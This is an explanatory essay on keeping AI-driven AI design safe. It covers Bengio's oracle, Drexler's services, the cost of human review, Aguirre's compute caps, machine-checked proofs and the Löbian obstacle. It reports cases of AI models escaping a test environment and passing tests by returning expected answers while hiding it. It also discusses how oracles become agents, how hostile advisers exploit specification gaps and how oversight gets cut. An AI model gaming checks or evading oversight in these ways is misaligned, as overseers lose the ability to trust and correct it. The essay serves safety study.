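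Consequence invariance strictly limits how engineers can improve the system. They cannot release several versions and keep the one whose answers led to the best outcomes. They have to choose between versions using the fixed training data, and can use what they learn after release only as data for a later training run. Bengio and colleagues admit that consequence invariance is hard to certify by watching a system's behaviour, so a reviewer would have to examine how its makers trained it.

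Their main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

```
P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell
```

They group all possible predictors by their score on the training objective. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training begins, and *C* is the most by which training can multiply that share. If, for illustration, *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. Bengio and his co-authors argue that *R* is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated wrong answers, or extremely wrong ones. They expect *C* to be small because nothing in training pushes towards that kind of coordination. The theorem assumes a limit on *C*, so the case for safety rests mostly on these arguments.

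The claim about *R* seems weakest for design advice, because approving a successor may depend on one answer. A plot that needs thousands of false answers is very unlikely to arise by accident, but a single estimate of 0.05 where the data support 0.6 would be enough to get a bad design approved. Reviewers could make such a mistake less likely by asking many separate questions about each design and checking that the answers agree.

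The safety case also excludes mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. It shows at most that the predictor is safe as judged by what the data support. If the data contain nothing about how a new kind of successor fails, an honest predictor with no hidden goal may still underrate the danger. The theorem also doesn't cover misuse, agents built on top of the predictor, or groups of interacting predictors.

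In the 2026 design, when more than one forecast would come true if given, separate code chooses between them by written rules that people can audit. This helps in the case of the laboratory that uses a forecast to decide whether to fund a project. Someone still has to decide what the rules should favour, but the oracle doesn't make that choice where people can't see it.

The safety case is theoretical. It lists requirements for the step that separates claims from facts but doesn't give a finished algorithm. The gambling game does test the harm bound, but on a very small scale, with only 1,024 possible theories. Later in July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components of Scientist AI at scale.

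### Competition, conversion and search

According to TRT World, Bengio told The Guardian that a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. LawZero would therefore have to keep up with the leading companies, and its starting budget was far too small for that. It plans to show that the method works and then persuade governments, donors or AI companies to pay for a full-scale version. Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) reported that Bengio was increasingly confident in the method but acknowledged that most leading laboratories were still pursuing agents, which could bring quicker profits and lower costs.

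Part of the reply is the 2025 paper's short-term plan to fine-tune an existing language model as a guardrail while the full system is under development. This would be much cheaper, but such a model has already learned to imitate people, so it lacks the protection that training from scratch is supposed to give. The other part is political. In an interview with CBS News, *“We're racing towards huge dangers,” AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, Bengio called for a slowdown in AI development, which would give a slower method time to catch up.

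A user could easily turn Scientist AI into an agent. Bengio and colleagues point out that a loop much like Tallinn's master program could do this by asking the AI at each step what an agent would do next. They propose having a second copy of the oracle refuse dangerous requests, but whoever controls the software can remove that copy. They accept that technical measures won't be enough without laws and treaties.

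A harder objection is that designing anything requires a search for designs that score well. An oracle can estimate the risk of a proposed design, but something has to come up with the design first. Bengio and his co-authors would use a generator that proposes designs with probability proportional to their scores, rather than always choosing the highest. Suppose a million ordinary designs each score 1, and one design that exploits a flaw in the scoring gets 1,000. A program that maximises the score always picks that one, while the generator picks it about once in 1,000 tries.

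The protection weakens as people demand better designs. Engineers can sharpen the generator to concentrate on high scores, and the 2025 paper mentions that similar adjustments turn it into an approximate optimiser. If it chooses in proportion to the cube of the score, it picks the flawed design 99.9% of the time. The paper also acknowledges that asking for plans of action could bring back the dangers of an agent, even without a reward. The 2026 version puts any search the system needs into separate code, and the predictor checks the results. People can inspect this code to see what the search selects for, but the search will still tend to find designs whose danger the predictor has underestimated.

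A reviewer who doubts an estimate can ask the predictor to list the statements it relied on, with a probability for each, and can then question any of them. Bengio and colleagues argue that a false but plausible explanation would usually make these probabilities inconsistent, which training penalises. They concede that the network might hold beliefs it can't put into words, which would be missing from any explanation.

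## Drexler's AI services and the cost of keeping people in the process

Bengio's 2026 design moves the search for good designs out of the predictor and into separate code. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, had already proposed a more thorough division of labour in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that AI can speed up its own development through many separate services. Each does one bounded job, and none is an agent that rewrites itself.

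Drexler's argument starts from the tasks people do in AI research, such as writing training algorithms, building tests, searching for better network designs and laying out chips. If AI can gradually take over human tasks in general, it can take over these too, and none of them requires a system that can do everything. By 2017 programs were finding new network designs and training rules. People still had to define what the programs searched through, and Drexler expected the deeper ideas to depend on human insight for some time.

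Drexler defined a service as a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. He treated general intelligence as an open-ended supply of services, including the service of developing new ones. The system that builds is separate from the system it builds, and each released version is fixed software that engineers can test before anyone uses it. He described this as "stable systems build stable systems". He thought that putting the whole research process into a single agent would make the job harder and gain nothing.

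### One improvement, step by step

Suppose engineers want a training method that uses 20% less computation. The table follows the request through a set of services adapted from Drexler's outline of an automated design system. The numbers are invented.

| Service | What it receives | What it delivers | What people decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | The request in ordinary language | A precise target, with a list of tests on which accuracy must not fall | Whether the target is what they meant |
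| Search | The target and a library of earlier methods | 500 candidate methods | Which kinds of method it may consider |
| Testing | The candidates and some small models to try them on | Scores, and the best five candidates | Which tests count |
| Criticism | The code of the best five | Possible faults in each | Which method to use |
| Training | The chosen method and approved data | A finished model that no longer changes | Whether to pay for the run |
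| Release | The finished model and a fresh set of tests | A report on its behaviour, then reports from its users | Whether to release or withdraw it |

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is a working example of the search and testing steps. It uses language models to generate programs and automatic tests to choose among them.

The successful method then goes into the library. In the next round, engineers might use it to train a replacement for the search service. The old service would have helped produce a better version of itself, which makes this a self-improvement loop, even though it never changed its own code and its inputs need not have mentioned the replacement. Drexler claims that the loop can run through a whole research organisation without running inside any one system.

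Drexler gave several reasons to think AI services would be safer. When developers optimise a service for one task, they remove activity that uses time and computing power without helping with that task. He wrote that such components would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". Developers can also control each service's size, what information it receives and how long it keeps that information, and they can have independent services criticise each other's work.

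That last reason resembles Bengio's point that plotting would waste computation, and has the same limit: it doesn't rule out a fault that improves the score. Drexler also accepted that services might behave like an agent when connected, even if none is an agent alone, and said this needed more study. No clear line separates safe services from a dangerous agent. He thought that people with access to advanced services would probably build an artificial general intelligence unless somebody prevented it. So his scheme is mainly an argument about the adviser, and doesn't limit what the successor's makers can ask for.

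### Two advantages for agents

Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* lists Drexler's report as an opposing view. The essay makes two arguments that need separate answers.

The first is economic. People want results, and a tool leaves them with work to do. People are also slow. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a share-trading system, better software can at most double the system's speed. Gwern's history of "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of programs, shows how the human contribution can fade. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked among the program's suggestions. From about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, including some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

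Drexler agreed that speed would push people to hand fast, "tactical" decisions to AI systems. He expected people to keep strategic decisions, where quality matters more than speed and mistakes do more harm. A system that can make an excellent decision can also offer a short list of excellent options for a person to choose from quickly. Developing a successor involves both kinds of decision. Nobody needs to approve each of the 500 candidates in the table, but the decision to release a finished model is rare enough that people can spend days on it.

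Gwern's second argument is that agents will also become more intelligent than tools, because choosing how to learn is a kind of action. An agent can choose which part of a problem to work on and for how long, which examples to train on, which experiments to run, and which architecture (the layout of its network) to use. A tool that gives its best guess from a fixed body of data makes none of these choices.

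Suppose a model solves problems up to some length between 1 and 1,000 steps and fails on longer ones, and a program has to find that limit. If the program gets results for lengths picked at random, it will typically need several hundred of them. If it can choose its own tests, it can try 500, then 250 or 750, and keep halving the range, so ten tests are enough. Gwern cites theoretical results of this kind, in which choosing the examples reduces the number needed for an error rate ε from around 1/ε to around log(1/ε). A more familiar case is DeepMind's AlphaGo, which first learned to predict the moves in human games of Go, then became superhuman by playing against itself and trying positions that the human records didn't contain.

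Gwern also offers a short proof that agents can't do worse than tools. An agent can always refrain from acting, so it can match a tool where actions don't help and do better where they do. Gwern acknowledges that the agent needs enough data to learn when to refrain. The proof also compares only the best possible agent with the best possible tool. It doesn't show that developers will get the best possible agent, or that the one they get will be safe.

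### Can separate services make those choices?

The economic argument applies to any product, including a delivery robot. The argument about intelligence applies directly to self-design, because building a better AI means choosing data, experiments and architecture. An adviser that can't test its ideas has to guess which will work. A developer who keeps the adviser passive therefore loses quality as well as speed, and giving the reviewers faster computers won't make up for it.

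Drexler's framework suggests dividing the choices among services. One service could look at a model's errors and return a list of training examples. Another could adjust the learning rate, the size of each change that training makes to the network. A third could run an approved list of experiments and stop. All three act in Gwern's sense, but only on a training run, and each job ends with a result that people or programs can inspect. Gwern's sense of "action" is very broad. It covers a network choosing which part of a photograph to examine, which is not what most people who worry about agents have in mind. Bengio's plan similarly divides the choices, using a second network to propose experiments.

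Splitting the choices between services can miss improvements when the choices interact. Suppose the current model scores 70. A new architecture alone would lower the score to 66, and new training data alone would lower it to 68, but the two together would raise it to 80. Each service tests its own change without the other's and rejects it because the score falls, so neither finds the combination that scores 80.

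Drexler counted coordination as a service, and a coordinating service that tested combinations of options would find the best one. But ten services with two options each produce 1,024 combinations. If testing them all is impractical, the coordinator has to choose which to test and keep track of the results. It then makes most of the choices on Gwern's list, using information from the whole project. It is still more limited than an agent acting freely in the world, because engineers can fix its budget and erase its memory when the project ends. These limits reduce performance more if the choices interact strongly or if results from one project would help with the next. Neither Drexler nor Gwern measured this effect.

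### What review costs

Gwern's trading example uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how far one slow step limits a whole process. Let *p* be the share of the work that AI takes over, measured by how long people used to spend on it, and let AI do that share *k* times faster. The whole project then speeds up by

```
speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / k)
```

If a development project used to take 100 days and AI now does 80 days of that work ten times faster, the AI's part takes 8 days. People still need 20 days for the rest, including review, so the project takes 28 days and is about 3.6 times faster overall. Even if the AI's part took no time, the project would still take 20 days, so it could be at most 5 times faster. The 80% is only an illustration, although Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a progression from chatbots that wrote short snippets of code to agents that write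 entire files.

| Share people still do | AI 10 times faster | AI 100 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If people do 20% of the work, making the AI 100 times faster instead of 10 times faster only raises the developer's overall speed-up from 3.6 to 4.8 times. Halving the human share while the AI stays 10 times faster gains more, so the pressure to cut human review grows as the AI improves.

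The comparison is worse with a competitor that hands the people's 20 days of work to AI as well. At ten times human speed, the competitor would finish in 10 days and the careful developer in 28. At 100 times human speed, the competitor would finish in one day and the careful developer in almost 21.

These figures probably overstate how much human review slows development, because other parts of the work are slow too. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that friction will hold back AI-driven research, since developers who put more computing power and more agents on a problem get more loss and repetition. Long training runs and physical experiments also take time that a better programmer can't remove. Suppose 20 of the original 100 days are such delays, 20 are review, and AI does the other 60 days' work ten times faster. The careful developer then needs 46 days, while a competitor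 who automates the review with the same speedup needs 28. With these numbers, the careful developer never takes more than twice as long, however fast the AI becomes.

Drexler thought that changing people's role in research could avoid most of the delay. He distinguished participation, which is work inside the research process, from guidance, which sets its aims and assesses its results, and monitoring, which watches for trouble and allows people to step in. Only participation necessarily slows the research. He applied this distinction to basic research on algorithms and components, which need not affect the world directly. For applications, he wanted much more human involvement, which he regarded as part of making a product that people want.

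When people monitor AI research from outside the process, they no longer delay it, but unchecked work builds up. Suppose monitors need 20 days to examine a round of research that the AI completes in 8. By the time they finish examining the first round, the AI has completed two more and is halfway through another, all based on work nobody has cleared. Three teams could keep up, but each verdict would still come 20 days after the round ended. If the AI needs only 0.8 days per round, the developer needs 25 teams, and the AI will complete 25 more rounds that build on the first before the monitors finish examining it.

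A late verdict is tolerable if the developer can throw away the later rounds and start again, which is usually possible for an algorithm that has stayed in the laboratory but not for a successor that people have released and copied. Drexler's line between research and applications is therefore a sensible place to require a full stop for review. There is less justification for using it to review the research only lightly, because a flawed training method affects every application that uses it, and the people testing an application may see only the finished model's behaviour.

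### Speeding up the reviewer

The other way to reduce the delay is to make review faster. If AI assistance cut review from 20 days to 5, the project would take 13 days, making it 7.7 times as fast as the original. What the developer gives up depends on the type of assistance.

A program can answer some questions automatically, such as whether a training method uses 20% less computation, so no reviewer needs to read the 495 candidates that did worse. This is fast and reliable, but only for what the program measures. AI can also sort the material, perhaps by marking 20 pages out of 1,000 for a person to read, but the reviewer then relies on the AI's sorting for the other 980.

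AI can also do the reviewing. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reported in *Import AI 455* (2026) that developers increasingly use AI to write code, write its tests and check it. The risk is that the author and the checker have the same weaknesses. Suppose a piece of code has 100 faults and an AI checker misses 10 of them. A second checker that independently misses one in ten would leave one, but a copy of the first might miss the same 10 and add nothing. Drexler relied on diverse, competing services for this reason. A laboratory that uses one model to write the code, the tests and the review gets very little benefit from diversity.

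Reports of faults are much easier to trust than reports that there are none. If an AI critic claims that a program fails on a certain input, the reviewer can run the program on that input and find out within minutes, but the reviewer has no such test when the critic reports that it found nothing wrong. AI assistance can therefore speed up the rejection of bad designs without weakening the check, but approvals sped up this way are only as reliable as the critic.

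The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, doubts that chains of AI overseers can work at all. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) imagines a fern that charms a first-grader into looking after it. The child writes instructions for a second-grader, who writes some for a third-grader, and so on up to the head of General Motors. Every handover may seem to go well, but the company will do what the fern wants only to the extent that its leaders happen to care about children and ferns. The analogy is fair if each overseer just trusts the next one, but less so if each can verify part of what comes back, as with the failing input.

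### Rules that allow only tools

Careful review is much easier to sustain if no competitor can skip it. Karnofsky proposed stopping people from launching unsafe agents. Aguirre has worked out in detail what such a policy might look like.

Aguirre classifies systems by autonomy, generality and intelligence, and counts a system as an AGI if it is strong in all three. Its developers would need approval before training it and would have to guarantee a limit on the risk of major harm before releasing it. They would also face strict liability, which means paying for harm even when they were not at fault. Developers of weak, narrow or passive systems could apply for exemption from this. A cap on computation, starting at 10²⁷ operations for training and 10²⁰ per second for running a model, would block superintelligence until countries agreed to raise it. Aguirre wants companies to work on tools instead.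 He accepts that cures for diseases would take longer to arrive and considers this a real drawback.

These rules are fairly lenient towards tools that help design AI. A search service that is expert only at finding network architectures is strong only in intelligence, so it would fall into the same tier as AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. That tier has no requirements before training, and whether it requires a safety case before release depends on the risk. The stricter rules apply to the successor, based on what it can do. This is reasonable, since a harmless model doesn't become dangerous because a program designed it. But a developer could use a powerful design tool in private for a long time before regulators had a successor to examine.

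Two of Aguirre's provisions apply to the design process. In a footnote, he suggests forbidding systems that can "autonomously self-improve", which would cover Tallinn's master program but probably not Drexler's services if a person approved every round, even without reading what they approved.

The other provision sets how computation is counted. Aguirre would include the computation behind any AI output that went into a model, and behind the outputs that went into that output, back to the point where a person made a significant change. This works well for training data written by an earlier model. Suppose a design tool accounts for 8 × 10²⁶ operations, and the model it designs takes another 4 × 10²⁶ to train. The total is 1.2 × 10²⁷, which is over the cap. If an engineer significantly changes the design first, the count might start again at that point and come to only 4 × 10²⁶. The rule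 therefore rewards developers for involving people, but someone would have to define "significant" carefully.

Design tools can also undermine the cap without anyone breaking a rule. Aguirre cites a study in which the computation needed for a given level of performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. After three years at that rate, a model trained at the cap would perform like one trained with about 16 times as much computation at the start. Tools that find better algorithms would make this happen sooner. Aguirre suggests that the international agency in charge could lower the cap, but it would have to do so repeatedly and against the wishes of companies that had just become more efficient.

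An oracle might not qualify as a tool under these rules either. Aguirre counts a system as passive only if it would remain very limited in its ability to act even after modest modification, and adding a master program of a few lines is a modest modification. Read strictly, the definition would exclude any general oracle that becomes a capable agent when someone puts it in a loop, and Aguirre says that such an oracle may be hard to build. But he lists GPT-4 as a system without strong autonomy, so he may have had a looser standard in mind.

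### "Aren't AIs just tools?"

Rules of this kind assume that developers can build a capable tool if the law requires one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, disputes this in *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It argues that engineers grow an AI through training rather than writing its behaviour line by line, so they can't make it a docile tool just because they want one. It also argues that as training makes systems more effective, they tend to become more driven and more like agents.

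MIRI gives examples from 2024 and 2025. OpenAI's o1 got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected answers without solving the problem, and users reported that it hid what it had done. MIRI adds that companies are trying to turn their systems into agents anyway, because customers and investors want agents. In July 2025 two OpenAI researchers announced that they had used their latest agent to train a better version of itself.

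The commercial motive is a reason for regulation, and Aguirre would agree. The claim about training is a more serious problem for him and for Drexler. The examples don't settle that claim. Both models were general systems that their developers had trained on long tasks and connected to other software, so they don't show that a narrow service would start making its own plans.

However, even narrow services can cheat on tests. Drexler expected optimisation to remove whatever didn't help a service do its task. But returning the expected answer is the easiest way to pass a test, so optimisation also favours doing that. In the training method example, the search service could produce a method that saves computation only on the small models used for testing, and the testing service would give it a high score. To catch this, the developer would need a critic that reads the code closely, or a trial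 on models that weren't used in the search.

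## Accepting a design only with a machine-checked proof

A formal proof can cover every case, while a test covers only the cases someone runs. People could therefore accept a design from a system they don't trust, provided the system also supplies a proof that the design has some stated property. The system could be an oracle, an agent or even a hostile program.

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro want to build every powerful AI system this way. They start from proof-carrying code, an idea in George Necula's 1998 thesis, and divide the work into four steps: discovering an algorithm, writing a specification, writing the code, and proving that the code meets the specification. AI can help with all four steps, but people keep control of the specification, and AI never writes the proof checker.

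A specification states precisely what a design must or must not do. A formal proof is a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. The proof checker confirms each step in order.

### From request to acceptance

Suppose engineers need a small routine for a successor that copies incoming messages into a memory region of 1,024 bytes. If it wrote past the end of the region, it could overwrite other parts of the program, including the code that limits what the successor may do. The region starts at address *B*, so its last byte is at *B* + 1023. A person writes the specification:

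```
for every message, and every address a that the routine writes to:
    B ≤ a ≤ B + 1023
```

An untrusted AI returns this routine, where `n` is the stated length of the message:

```
i = 0
while i < n and i < 1024:
    memory[B + i] = message[i]
    i = i + 1
```

It also returns a formal proof, which in ordinary language goes like this:

1. `i` starts at 0 and only increases, so it is at least 0 at every write.
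2. The routine writes only after checking that `i` is below 1024, so `i` is at most 1023 at every write.
3. Each write goes to address *B* + `i`, which therefore lies between *B* and *B* + 1023.

A trusted program uses the code and the specification to work out which statement needs a proof, so the AI can't substitute an easier one. If the checker accepts every step of the proof, the engineers install the routine. If not, they reject it without having to find out what is wrong with it.

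Suppose the AI had written `i <= 1024` by mistake. The routine would write one byte too far, but only for messages longer than 1,024 bytes. Someone who tested it on a million shorter messages would find nothing wrong. The checker would reject the proof at step 2, because `i` could now be 1024.

Checking a proof is much easier than finding one. With only two options at each of 40 steps, there are about a trillion possible sequences, but a checker has to look at only the 40 steps in the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a 300-line program that checks proofs in Metamath, a library of formal mathematics, in time proportional to each proof's length. They also point out that a prover can search much faster by splitting a problem up. Splitting the 40 steps into two halves of 20 leaves about two million sequences to try.

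Requiring a machine-checked proof avoids much of the problem with explanations that Yudkowsky raised against Karnofsky's tool AI proposal. A persuasive argument has no effect on a proof checker, and the reviewer doesn't have to follow the adviser's reasoning, though they still have to understand the specification.

### What the proof leaves open

The specification above covers only where the routine writes, so a routine that does nothing would also meet it. The AI's routine does copy messages, but it drops everything after the first 1,024 bytes. If a message's stated length is greater than its real length, the routine also copies whatever lies in memory after the message, which might be a password.

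The proof also assumes that the compiler translates the code correctly and that the computer works as described. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through physical weaknesses in the hardware. In one such attack, Rowhammer, a program accesses the same rows of a memory chip so often that bits in neighbouring rows change. A program can do this without writing outside its own region of memory.

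Gaps like these matter more if the adviser is hostile. Many routines will meet a specification, and a hostile adviser can pick the one whose unspecified behaviour does the most harm, just as Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle could pick the one flawed design on a list.

Engineers can still write a specification that requires a proof that the successor's program never opens a network connection. Unlike an ordinary box, this would carry the restriction over to every version that passes the check, however capable it is. But the proof wouldn't cover what the successor's answers lead people to do.

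### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a program that must find a proof before changing itself. The program starts with an ordinary problem-solving routine and a proof searcher. Its axioms describe the hardware, the program's initial code, what its designers know about the environment, and a utility function to maximise.

The searcher looks for a program that would rewrite the machine and a proof that running this program now gives higher expected utility than leaving the machine as it is. When it finds both, the machine runs the program, which may replace any part of the machine, including the searcher. The search would continue if the machine were left unchanged, so the proof has to show that switching now is better than waiting for a better rewrite. Schmidhuber concluded that each accepted change is the best available, relative to the axioms, the machine's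 resources and its initial way of searching.

A Gödel machine has to ignore every improvement whose benefit it can't prove. Schmidhuber replied that if no proof exists, people can't do much either. That seems to overlook how regularly engineers adopt improvements on the evidence of tests, and the later Darwin Gödel Machine replaces the proof with tests. The machine also judges improvement by its utility function, so if the designers wrote the wrong one, it may prove that a harmful change is an improvement.

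### Why a system can't simply trust its successor's proofs

A subtler problem arises when the successor also acts on proofs. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff (2013) named it the Löbian obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) studied it in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, using an agent with two parts. An untrusted "suggester" proposes an action, with a proof that it should turn out at least as well as a safe default, such as doing nothing. A verifier checks the proof, and if it is invalid, the agent takes the default. The proposed action may be to replace the agent with a successor.

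Let *T* be the axioms and rules that both agent and successor use. The agent wants to prove that the successor will act well, but it can't go through the successor's actions one at a time. As MIRI's *New report* (2015) explains, a system that could predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart. The agent knows only that the successor will act on proofs in *T*, so it needs a general principle:

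```
if T proves that an action is good, then the action is good
```

Anyone who trusts *T* will accept that if *T* proves X, then X is true. But by Löb's theorem, *T* can prove this about itself only for statements X that it already proves. If *T* proved it for every X, it would prove every statement, including that 0 = 1 and that the worst possible rewrite is good.

The argument for the theorem uses a sentence L, constructed to mean "if *T* proves L, then X".

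1. Suppose *T* proves L. Checking a proof is mechanical, so *T* can also prove that it proves L. From these two facts, *T* proves X.
2. *T* can carry out that reasoning itself, so it proves "if *T* proves L, then *T* proves X".
3. By assumption, *T* proves "if *T* proves X, then X". Combining this with step 2, *T* proves "if *T* proves L, then X".
4. That sentence is L. So *T* proves L, and by step 1 it proves X.

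Fallenstein and Soares gave an example, the procrastination paradox, of how blanket trust goes wrong. An agent wants someone to press a button and doesn't care when. It reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have a proof that a later version will. Either way the button will be pressed, so the agent waits. Every later version reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button. An agent that uses standard set theory can't justify waiting, so it presses the button, but for the same reason it can't approve obviously safe changes to itself.

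Limits on computing time don't obviously help, since *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited resources.

One partial remedy is a ladder of theories. *T*₀ is standard set theory, *T*₁ adds the axiom that whatever *T*₀ proves is true, and so on. An agent that starts with *T*₇ can trust a successor that uses *T*₆, but after seven rewrites it reaches *T*₀ and can't approve another in this way. Fallenstein and Soares thought a second remedy more promising, an endless series of theories, each of which proves the next reliable, but only for claims that a computer could test up to any given time, such as "the AI does not destroy the world before time *t*". This allows any number of rewrites.

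A third approach is to replace proof with probability, because Löb's theorem doesn't apply to probabilistic reasoning. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketch proofs that certain agents would never strictly prefer to modify themselves. They find these results unsatisfying, partly because one of them assumes that the agent's separate choices never work against each other. Using probability doesn't avoid every problem, though, since Fallenstein and Soares reported that an earlier probabilistic system ran into the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

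### When people keep the checker

The obstacle matters much less if people use a fixed checker to check each design before accepting it. They already believe, for reasons outside *T*, that what *T* proves is true. In each round, the checker confirms that *T* proves that the new design meets the specification, and people conclude that it does. They can repeat this for a hundred rounds without needing *T* to prove that everything it proves is true.

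The Löbian obstacle can return if people stop approving each round and want a proof that all of a successor's descendants will be safe. They could instead accept a proof that the successor never installs anything the checker hasn't passed. That proof would only be about what the code does, and people, rather than the system, would have to trust the checker. The drawback is that no version could adopt stronger axioms without asking them. A faster checker is easier to allow if it is proved to accept only what the old one would accept.

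*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes a small system built by Nada Amin, a computer scientist at Harvard. The system is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, and it can change its own rules. Anyone, including a language model, can propose a change, but it takes effect only with a proof that a proof checker accepts. The proof must show that the change extends the language without altering what already worked.

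One accepted change lets a number act as a multiplier, so that `(2 3 4)` gives 24, while `(+ 1 2)` still gives 3. The checker rejects a change that would double every numerical result. The rules for accepting changes can also change, but only through another checkpoint one level up. Amin's condition protects existing behaviour, but it would also block a correction if that behaviour were wrong.

### Harm, the world and neural networks

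The memory routine has a simple specification that only needs to describe the inside of a computer. Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Bengio, Tegmark and Omohundro, want guarantees about harm to people, which require a specification of harm, a mathematical model of the world and a verifier that connects the two. They accept upper bounds on the probability of harm as well as outright proofs.

They concede that harm is hard to specify. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on many facts, and people disagree about borderline cases. A simpler measure may match people's judgement well until a system starts optimising for it. They suggest, in part, starting with narrower requirements, such as a DNA synthesiser that can't make certain pathogens. It can also help to specify the whole system instead of its parts. For example, a collision is fairly easy to define, but nobody can define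 correct recognition of a pedestrian in every image. AI could help by finding cases where two draft specifications conflict.

They also argue that most other approaches to safety need a formal statement of what the system should do. This reply is weaker when the question is whether to accept a design, because a person who tests a successor, unlike a proof checker, can reject it for behaviour that nobody had thought to forbid.

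The world model raises a similar difficulty. If the model has a chance ε of being wrong at each step, a guarantee proved for *n* steps should hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. At an error rate of 0.1%, that is only 37% after 1,000 steps. Dalrymple and colleagues would include this uncertainty in the calculation. They would also allow for a range of things each person might do and require the design to be safe in every case. That avoids predicting people exactly, but if the range is wide, hardly any useful action will pass.

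They add that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans would need an accurate model of the world, so such models must be possible. This is plausible, but people might still be unable to read or check the model. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that anyone can prove a real general AI safe and warns that a revision of physics could make a proof irrelevant. A revision of physics seems the lesser worry, because existing theories are very reliable under ordinary conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even perfect physics wouldn't reveal which molecules are toxic without facts about human cells.

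Another objection is that neural networks are too large to verify. Tegmark and Omohundro largely accept this and expect that powerful verified systems generally won't be neural networks. They argue that networks are uniquely good at learning, but that ordinary code can run an algorithm just as efficiently once a network has found it. AI would write that code directly or extract it from the network. This is much easier to imagine for a sorting method than for a language model, whose abilities may not reduce to any program short enough to verify. Tegmark and Omohundro also worry that an AI may need to reach human level before it can express all its knowledge as code, which might be too late.

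Engineers can instead leave the network unverified and verify the system around it. For example, a network might drive a car with a simpler, verified controller ready to take over. Similarly, verified code could limit a successor's memory, connections and computation. This would confine the successor more reliably, but its output could still cause harm when people act on it.

Tegmark and Omohundro nevertheless call proof the only path to controllable AGI. They argue that a computer has finitely many states, so any safety property that has no proof can be violated, and a capable enemy might find out how. But even when a proof exists, the shortest one may be far too long for anyone to discover. Failing to find a proof is therefore poor evidence of a flaw, and a developer who insists on a proof will reject many safe designs.

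### AI-written proofs in 2025 and 2026

Tegmark and Omohundro correctly expected AI to transform theorem proving soon. The best result they could cite was a 2022 system from Meta that proved 82.6% of the theorems in Metamath, all of which people had already proved. By July 2025 an OpenAI model could solve five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but it wrote its proofs in ordinary language and three former medallists graded them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*. After OpenAI tried ten research problems in February 2026, *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) still described correctness as hard to establish without expert review.

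In August 2026 OpenAI published solutions to ten problems that had been open for at least ten years, with formal proofs in Lean, a programming language with its own proof checker. An early version of its Astra model produced the solutions. Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes OpenAI as saying that finding all ten cost roughly $2,000 and that the model formalised each argument afterwards. Quartz (2026) reported that the proofs contain no "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing step.

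On 6 October, OpenAI published a much larger set of results, 722 manuscripts in 372 related groups, after giving an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Only about 42% of the main results had a formal proof, and OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors. The next day, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), OpenAI revised fourteen manuscripts and withdrew three others because of a sign error, which is the sort of mistake that a proof checker catches.

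Dalrymple and colleagues had suggested a more restricted prover, trained only on mathematics and computer science and connected only to a proof checker. This very narrow oracle would have almost no knowledge of the outside world. Astra's proofs are just as valid, but as a general-purpose model it has much more of the knowledge needed to exploit a gap in a specification.

How far this ability carries over to AI design depends on the specification. A mathematical problem usually starts with a precise statement, which an expert can compare with the Lean version. If the two differ, the checker may accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Most of what people want from a successor has no agreed statement to compare with the formal specification.

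Software with precise requirements should benefit first. People have written seL4, a small but complete operating system kernel, with proofs of its properties. Tegmark and Omohundro describe the effort as gargantuan, but AI provers could do much of that work. There is less evidence that they can handle large programs than that they can handle mathematics, and Amin's interpreter is a small demonstration. Suitable tasks would include login systems, memory routines like the one above, and translations of old code into safer languages.

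In AI development, an adviser that proposes a faster way to do a calculation used in training can also prove that the result is the same as before. But most new training methods produce a different network, which engineers still have to test to find out whether it is better.

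## AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine: programs that improve their own machinery

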